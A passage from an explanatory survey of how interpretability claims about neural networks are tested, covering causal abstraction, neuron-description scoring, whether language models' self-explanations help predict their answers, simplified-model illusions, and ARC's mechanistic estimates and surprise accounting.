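Another response is to prefer the simplest description that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity can also conflict with fit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that follows an algorithm on all inputs but one. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated algorithm with a built-in exception. The simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network makes a mistake on that input. If so, the best explanation is not always the one with the highest IIA.

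The same paper responds to the 2025 theorem. It accepts that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that an unrestricted map can match to it, since the map would let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But it denies that every such match is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do in cases they have not examined, and an algorithm helps with this only if the network handles new cases in the same way. The paper compares this to a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child had learned to compare pairs in general, we would expect the child to solve a version with up and down arrows instead of faces. Failure would show that the original test had not captured what the child had learned.

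This response is the most convincing because it can be checked. The maps that scored highly on familiar names but failed on new ones did not pass. The paper also cites work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables inside models and found that this helped to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. But the response also means that causal abstraction is not enough on its own to test a description. Researchers have to add a prediction test to tell a real mechanism from an artefact of the map.

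One could also give up the demand for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. If an explanation of a network is only a tool for prediction or control, it may not matter that others would work equally well. It matters more to someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer, for example whether it followed a rule or recalled a memorised case.

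### What a passed test supports

A high faithfulness score is evidence that the chosen parts are enough to produce a behaviour on the tested inputs when the other parts are switched off in a particular way. It doesn't show that the network depends on those parts alone, or that the researcher has interpreted them correctly. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is evidence that the network responds to certain swaps as the algorithm predicts. If the same kind of map scores badly on a network with random weights, the high IIA is evidence about the network and not just about the map.

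Failures are often more informative than successes. Wang and colleagues' circuit could have passed on any number of random sets K and still been incomplete, as a single failing set showed. For the same reason, a description gains more support from the failure of a plausible rival than from its own high score. The Pizza formula's 99 per cent fit is persuasive largely because the Clock formula reached only 75 per cent on the same network.

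These results may not hold for new kinds of input. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to devise sentences that might confuse GPT-2, in which both names occur twice before the blank. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent on the original sentences. The circuit helped them find this weakness but did not fully explain it. On the new sentences, the heads that normally suppress the repeated name also attended to the second mention of the other name, and none of the sentences used to develop the original description contained such a mention.

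## Testing predictions on new inputs

An account of a network may fit the inputs used to form it but fail on others, as Wang and colleagues' circuit partly did. In a prediction test, the researcher looks for such failures by writing down what the account implies for new inputs before running the network on them.

Someone could forecast different things about the cat-and-dog classifier. They might forecast how strongly the ear neuron will activate on a new photograph. They might forecast which label the classifier will give that photograph, which requires no knowledge of neurons. Or they might take a photograph whose label they already know and forecast the label after an edit, such as painting out the ears.

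Someone could forecast the ear neuron's activation perfectly without knowing whether the neuron affects the label. Forecasts about edits are better than forecasts of labels at exposing a shortcut such as the sofa rule. But most small edits don't change the label, so always predicting the old label is a strong baseline.

### Scoring a description of a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the forecasting of activations. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and to score its own descriptions. The method became known as simulation scoring:

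1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). It writes a short description of what activates the neuron, for example "months of the year".
2. GPT-4 receives the description and some passages without the activations, and estimates the activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

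If tᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the estimate, and t̄ and p̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. Here is an invented case for the description "months of the year":

| | Rain | fell | in | March | and | in | Leeds |
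|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One large match can outweigh a smaller miss, so the correlation is 0.88 even though nothing in the description explains why the neuron activates on "Leeds".

Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the description covered most of the neuron's strongest activations. It also warned that even these descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. The descriptions also don't cover what a neuron does once it is active. A neuron that activates on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences.

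### False alarms and rare events

A high score can also hide errors on ordinary text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that the score came from only ten passages per neuron, five that contained its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but GPT-4 describes it as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will lower the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

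EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a related weakness. A simulator that marks every "stop" can achieve a high correlation even if the neuron activates on "stop" only in certain contexts.

False alarms matter most when the event is rare, and many neurons are active on only a small share of text. Suppose someone turns a description into a detector that flags the passages on which a neuron should fire. The detector flags 95 per cent of the passages on which the neuron does fire (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). The neuron fires on 1 per cent of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the results would be:

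| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are right. The detector is correct on 95 per cent of all passages, but someone who always predicted "no" would be correct on 99 per cent. For half of the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to rise to about 99 per cent. A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages would hide the problem, because 95 per cent of the alarms would be right.

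### Checking the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues avoided this trap by sampling directly from the cases that a description picks out. They chose 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for strings that did activate the neuron, and checked whether these fitted the description. This gave two measures:

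- Precision is the share of strings fitting the description that activate the neuron. The average was 0.64.
- Recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the description. The average was 0.50.

The neurons failed to activate on 36 per cent of the strings that should have activated them according to their descriptions, and half of the strings that did activate them did not fit the descriptions. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The harmonic mean of precision and recall was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture something about the neurons. But within this top group, a neuron's original score was almost uncorrelated with how well its description did on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

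Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions by changing neurons' activations. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those about numbers, verbs or places, and swapped their activations in this way on tasks that depended on the concept.

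On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions worked about as well as swapping random ones. Neurons described as numerical did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences. No single neuron could change the model's answer in the expected way on any task.

A description of what activates a neuron can be correct even if the neuron contributes little by itself because hundreds of others carry the same information. The intervention results therefore don't show that the descriptions are false. The error rates are stronger evidence against the descriptions because they measure how well the descriptions predict activations. The interventions show that even with an accurate forecast of activations, an engineer would not know which neurons to edit.

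Later work kept the basic idea but changed the scoring. EleutherAI proposed asking a language model only whether a whole passage contains the feature. This is easier than estimating an activation for every token, and it takes little enough compute to cover many more passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scores that take less compute, for features found by sparse autoencoders. One of them, intervention scoring, measures how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are, and it explained some features that existing methods missed. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) suggests a stricter test, at least as a thought experiment. If people could really predict a model's features, the model should work almost as well with their predictions in place of the real activations.

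*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) still used correlation to grade models trained to describe features, and found that a model and its close variants described that model's features best.

### Predicting a model's answer after a change

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. These explanations are a convenient source of predictions because they don't require access to the network's internals, but a model may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

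*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Predicting the original answer would be too easy, because the explanation often gives it away. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

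In one example, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 answers "no" when asked whether it is. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it leads the reader to a wrong prediction about GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Readers then inferred the model's answer to each one, or set the question aside if the explanation did not imply any answer. The remaining questions gave two scores:

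- Precision = (questions on which the readers' inference matches the model's answer) / (questions for which readers could infer an answer)
- Generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of those questions)

If readers can infer answers to six of the ten questions and five of those match the model's answers, the precision is 83 per cent. Generality is higher for explanations that cover more varied cases. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of their three content words, so their similarity is 1/3 by one of the measures used. If these were the only two questions, generality would be 1 − 1/3, or 2/3.

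On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4 and about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues forced the models to justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02), so training models to give explanations that people like may not make them more informative about the models.

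The study didn't measure how well readers could have predicted the answers without an explanation. Many of the 80-odd per cent might have been obvious from the question alone. More recent studies measure this baseline and report the gain over it.

### How much explanations help

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to guess how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Participants did this with and without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question.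 Some explanations led participants to abandon a correct guess because of a detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

When language models did the guessing instead of people, explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted GPT-4 fairly well without explanations. These gains don't reliably measure what people learn from explanations, because on the questions that people also answered, the language model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

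Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven existing datasets and mostly asked for a judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The follow-up case was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Using existing records kept the changes realistic. Five other language models predicted the answers, with and without seeing the explanations.

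A gain of six points means more when there is little room for improvement, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent.

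The averages hide some bad failures. Depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the same number of people would die either way. But when the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

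The type of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three smaller models answer questions about a passage, then tested whether another language model could predict their answers to a second question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped far more than a justification written afterwards. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word added almost nothing.

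| Task | Who predicted | Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 28 people | Reasoning or justification | 2 |
| Yes/no questions | Weaker language model | Reasoning or justification | about 30 |
| Yes/no questions | Stronger language model | Reasoning or justification | about 15 |
| Judgements about records | Five language models | Model's own explanation | 4 to 11 |
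| Questions about a passage | One language model | Justification after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Questions about a passage | One language model | Reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |

Most of these gains come from learning about the question, or about how any competent model would approach it, rather than about the particular model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the substitutes produced roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain. Reasoning transferred less well in Hong and Roth's study of passages, where Llama's reasoning added 24 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18 when predicting the other two models.

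Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which appeared in all five families of models they tested. They take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The evidence for this is good, but the advantage is small, between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models' outputs are partly random. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an ideal forecaster who always named the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for another. The actual gain was about 35 per cent for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

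### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In these studies, the new questions closely resemble the old ones. Predictions are most valuable, and hardest to get right, when a network receives inputs unlike any that researchers have studied it on.

Researchers often simplify a network's activations, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most, and then interpret what is left. This assumes that the simplified network behaves like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running both networks.

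Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets. After "([]", for example, the network should predict ")". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To find the bracket that needs closing, the network's second attention layer compares positions, each represented by a list of numbers. The researchers simplified the network by reducing these lists to as few as four dimensions. On familiar patterns of nesting, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions failed on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

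Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original. Another simplification would have led them to overestimate it. The second layer normally spreads its attention over several positions, though most of it goes to one. Forcing all of it onto that position made almost no difference on familiar patterns or on new ones of ordinary depth. On deeper nesting, this simplified network did slightly better than the original, so anyone relying on it would have missed some of the original's errors.

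Larger networks trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap when tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest for tasks that require precise copying, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. With one attention head simplified, a network's predictions of repeated names matched the original's 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent of the time in the unfamiliar languages.

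A likely reason is that simplification keeps whatever varies most, even though it may be less important than what is discarded. In the bracket networks, the simplified representation kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates the effect in a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When only two directions were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four directions.

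Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified only one component at a time, so their results don't show that every simplification fails. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition is safer because researchers can check it on every possible input. They can't do that for a language model, and agreement on familiar text gives little assurance about other inputs.

### Predicting without finding the cause

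In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had more success with unfamiliar inputs, though with a drawback. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. The rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but is not properly nested. No such string occurred in training.

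Li and colleagues examined each network's attention on familiar strings. In some networks, certain attention heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from those where they had not. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers could therefore predict a network's behaviour on the new strings from its attention on familiar ones.

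Ablation suggested that these heads were a sign of the nesting rule rather than the parts of the network that carry it out. Removing some types of head made the network follow the rule more, so those heads had been suppressing it.

Li and colleagues accept this. They compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance without identifying a mechanism, and they call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether the things it describes are real. This is reasonable if the goal is to know when a network will fail. But such a correlation comes from a population of similar networks, and there is little reason to trust it for a network with a different design or training. Someone who knew why the heads and the rule go together could better predict where the correlation will fail.

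### What an interpretation should risk

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to judge a model. An interpretation is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. Otherwise, an engineer who relies on it to fix a fault cannot discover that it identified the wrong cause. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including after small changes to the data. Otherwise, an apparent flaw in the model's reasoning may be noise. It is predictive if developers can use it to predict what the model will do under untested conditions, which would let them find failures before users do.

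Lee and colleagues distinguish their sense of "prediction" from the usual one in machine learning, which is a model's output. In their sense, the researcher makes the prediction, and its success or failure is evidence about the researcher's understanding.

The main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the model to write the masculine "el" might then represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If "male", the model is only expressing the gender given in the input. Both readings are falsifiable, and both hold up however often one repeats the analysis on similar data. They lead to different predictions only for text about a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who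 is not a man. An engineer needs to know which reading is right to decide whether the model needs fixing.

This is the strongest part of the argument, and it also applies to the problem of identifiability. When many descriptions fit the same evidence, we can look for an input on which they predict different outputs. This doesn't always work, since two descriptions may predict the same output for every possible input, as the two algorithms for XOR did.

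Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against the three standards and find that none meets them all. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on their training data. The ratings are broad judgements and some are debatable. For example, they rate attention patterns as failing all three standards, including prediction, but Li and colleagues used attention patterns to forecast behaviour on new data. Whether a method is predictive seems to depend on the claim and the network as well as the method.

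### The second black box

The main objection to prediction as a test of understanding is that a second black box can pass it. Someone could record a language model's answers to a million questions and train another network to imitate them. The imitator might predict the original's answers better than any researcher's account, but nobody would understand either network. An exact copy of the model would predict it perfectly, apart from any randomness. Chen and colleagues make the same point about a model's raw weights.

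One reply is to test the explanation rather than the predictor. In the studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, the predictors were themselves black boxes, but the same predictor guessed with and without the explanation. If it did better with an explanation than it did without one, the gain must have come from the explanation. An explanation could still help by giving hints about the task, which is why the comparison with other models' explanations is important.

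Another reply is to limit what counts as a predictor. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations alone and measures how closely it tracks the black box. This test can catch errors that a reader might miss. During development, a coding mistake reversed the direction of every explanation, so that factors which raised the black box's output appeared to lower it. The resulting predictor did worse than one that always guessed the average. With the correct explanations, the predictor tracked the black box closely on the paper's datasets. The limit could also be stricter, counting only predictions that a person can work out from the explanation unaided. A second network would then not count as an explanation, but so far explanations have barely improved people's predictions.

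A third reply is to ask for predictions about the network's interior. An imitator of the cat-and-dog classifier has no neuron that corresponds to the original's ear neuron, so it cannot predict what ablating that neuron will do. The objection can still be raised here, because an imitator trained on the results of thousands of ablations might predict the result of the next ablation of the same kind. But it would have to be retrained for each new kind of intervention, whereas a person who knew that two edge detectors feed the ear neuron could work out many of the consequences without seeing an example.

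## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running examples

An imitator can pass a prediction test by learning from examples of the network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes a test in which examples alone don't count as evidence. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning an estimate of its average performance deduced from its structure. A description of the mechanism then has to yield a number, which anyone can check by running the network. In practice, ARC often estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss and easier to discuss.

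### Deducing an average

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and it has no bias. The weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation uses the weights and the input distribution, without running the neuron. Estimating the average by running the neuron on random inputs would take about 340,000 runs for a typical error of 0.001.

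ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier accepts only 10,000 possible photographs, and a researcher who knows nothing about its structure starts by guessing that it labels half of them "cat". The researcher runs 100 at random and gets "cat" every time. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate that the classifier labels 100 per cent of the photographs "cat". Under ARC's rule, the 100 results don't change the guess for the other 9,900 photographs, so the estimate is (100 + 9,900 × 0.5) / 10,000, or 50.5 per cent.

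Sampling does better here. To match it, the researcher has to find the reason for the results, such as a constant in the last layer so large that the "cat" score is always the highest. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the researcher may not assume that they are correlated on others without deducing it from the weights. This rule excludes much of the usual evidence in interpretability, including the scores for neuron descriptions.

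### Rare events

ARC accepts this handicap because sampling fails when the behaviour of interest is very rare. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a detector that inspects a model's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. Suppose it raises a flag only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a flag is then

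10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Without knowledge of the structure, a researcher would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one flag. A researcher who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately from about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about 3 million inputs in total. Understanding why each condition holds could reduce that number further.

This method works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single unusual phrase triggers all of them, the true probability could be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Testing on random inputs can't feasibly confirm a figure of 10⁻¹⁸, so the researcher has to trust the claim, based on the network's structure, that the conditions are independent.

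### Scoring an estimate against sampling

ARC scores mechanistic estimates in two ways. One is the mean squared error for a given amount of computation, where the error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Random sampling is the baseline. If a network's accuracy is p, an estimate from N random inputs has a mean squared error of

p(1 − p) / N

For an accuracy of 95 per cent and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.00000475, or a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate for one network might be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, or over many copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

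ARC conjectures that, for any computing budget, some mechanistic method has a mean squared error at least as low as that of random sampling, if the method is given suitable advice. This is a rough statement of its matching sampling principle. The advice is an explanation of the network's structure, and it must be no longer than the network's list of weights.

Neyman and colleagues give their reasons in *ARC progress update*, a forum version of the same article. Suppose a program takes 100 true-or-false inputs, and a simple calculation suggests that it outputs "true" half the time, but the real figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the program's structure must account for it. Different parts of the program may reuse the same inputs and therefore be correlated, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps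 only the first ten inputs matter, and the program happens to output "true" on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. ARC's rule permits running the program like this because there is a reason for ignoring the other inputs.

Under this first statement of the principle, the advice could simply contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues prevent this by requiring the same advice to help with randomly chosen questions. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the estimator might have to give the share of "cat" labels for photographs with a randomly chosen background, drawn from so many that short advice could not list all the answers.

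*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out another weakness of mean squared error. For a very rare event, always answering "zero" gives a tiny absolute error. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, the squared error is 10⁻³⁶, and sampling would need more than 10¹⁸ inputs to improve on it. A method could therefore match sampling on this score and still be useless for the problem that motivated it. For rare events, the error relative to the true probability is a better measure.

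### Counting surprise in bits

The second score is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes. It measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have an explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and a certain event carries none. The score is

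total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that could have been different, such as its adjustable numbers. An explanation with a special clause for every case scores badly on this term. The second term counts what the explanation leaves unexplained, so a vague explanation scores badly on it.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

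| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so specifying that the final gate is OR takes one bit and reduces the total surprise by almost 150 bits.

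The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of corresponding positions in the two halves. In the first layer, a NOT gate is always present in one half and absent in the other. In later layers, the halves agree. This makes opposite outputs from the two halves slightly more likely, which raises the chance of "true" from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern takes 15 bits to describe and saves about 15, so it barely helps by itself.

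The NOT pattern becomes valuable with the last pattern, which covers seven pairs of gates and takes seven bits. If we swap AND with OR and reverse the inputs, we get a circuit that always gives the opposite answer. One half must therefore output "true" whenever the other outputs "false", so the final OR gate always outputs "true". Someone who judged each observation only by its immediate benefit might have discarded the NOT pattern.

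Surprise accounting also defines full understanding, which a mechanistic estimate achieves if its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Picking one option out of 1,024, or 2¹⁰, takes 10 bits of optimisation. In the example, the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its exact opposite, so there is no further structure to find. For a trained network, the number of bits of optimisation is hard to determine, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

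Under this definition, ARC accepts a table of facts as the explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided no other explanation has lower total surprise. That partly answers Lillicrap and Kording's worry about a network that stores what it has learned about balloons piece by piece. The score should also penalise the flexible alignment maps that let Sutter and colleagues fit an algorithm to an untrained network, because every adjustable number in the map would add to the surprise of the explanation.

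### Proofs and estimates

ARC developed these ideas partly in response to work on proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. They used the length of each proof and the tightness of its bound to measure understanding.

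Checking every possible input proves the exact accuracy, but this proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no work. Between these extremes, Gross and colleagues found proofs that used the network's structure. Proofs that used more of the structure could be shorter for the same bound, or give a tighter bound for the same length. The two terms in surprise accounting correspond to length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added together.

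Unlike an estimate, a proof gives certainty, but ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that make no practical difference. It has to assume the worst about each, and these allowances add up until the bound is too loose to be informative. In Gross and colleagues' results, shorter proofs did give looser bounds.

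The missing step is often a proof that some pattern does not exist, which is notoriously hard to find. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but without evidence of a pattern, a tenth is the sensible estimate. Similarly, when circuit researchers say that one curve detector activates another, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the effect. ARC wants to allow such default assumptions and revise the estimate if someone finds a pattern that contradicts them.

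In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) applied this approach to the same transformer. Wu estimated the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, approximating the small interactions that a proof would have to bound. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were. Unlike those bounds, the estimates were not guaranteed and could have been too high as well as too low.

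### Finding the second-largest number

*AlgZoo* is also the name of a collection of small networks that ARC released in January 2026 as test cases. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons:

new activations = max(0, A × old activations + B × next number)

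After the last number, the network multiplies the activations by a third table of weights, C, to get a score for each position. The position with the highest score is its answer. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, A has d² weights, B has d and C has nd.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
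| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's handmade version, one hidden neuron ends up with the second number minus the first, and the other with the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5 the final activations are 2 and 0, and the output weights turn these into scores of 2 and −2. The first position has the higher score, so the network correctly picks it. For 5, 3 the activations and scores are reversed.

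The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores follows one of six simple formulas, depending on which region the inputs fall in. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network has to give the two numbers equal weight to be always right, and it does so to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

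ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities (11 bits each, since 2¹¹ = 2,048). The explanation leaves almost nothing to be attributed to chance. Training probably had to produce the near-equalities, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

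Checking region by region becomes impractical as the number of steps increases, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of this.

The 432-parameter network was hard to explain, but ARC found five features in its hidden neurons that it could describe. One holds the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest. Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and in two of them that maximum leaves out one particular earlier number. Such "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out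 either of the others doesn't change it, so 9 must be the largest number and 7 the second largest.

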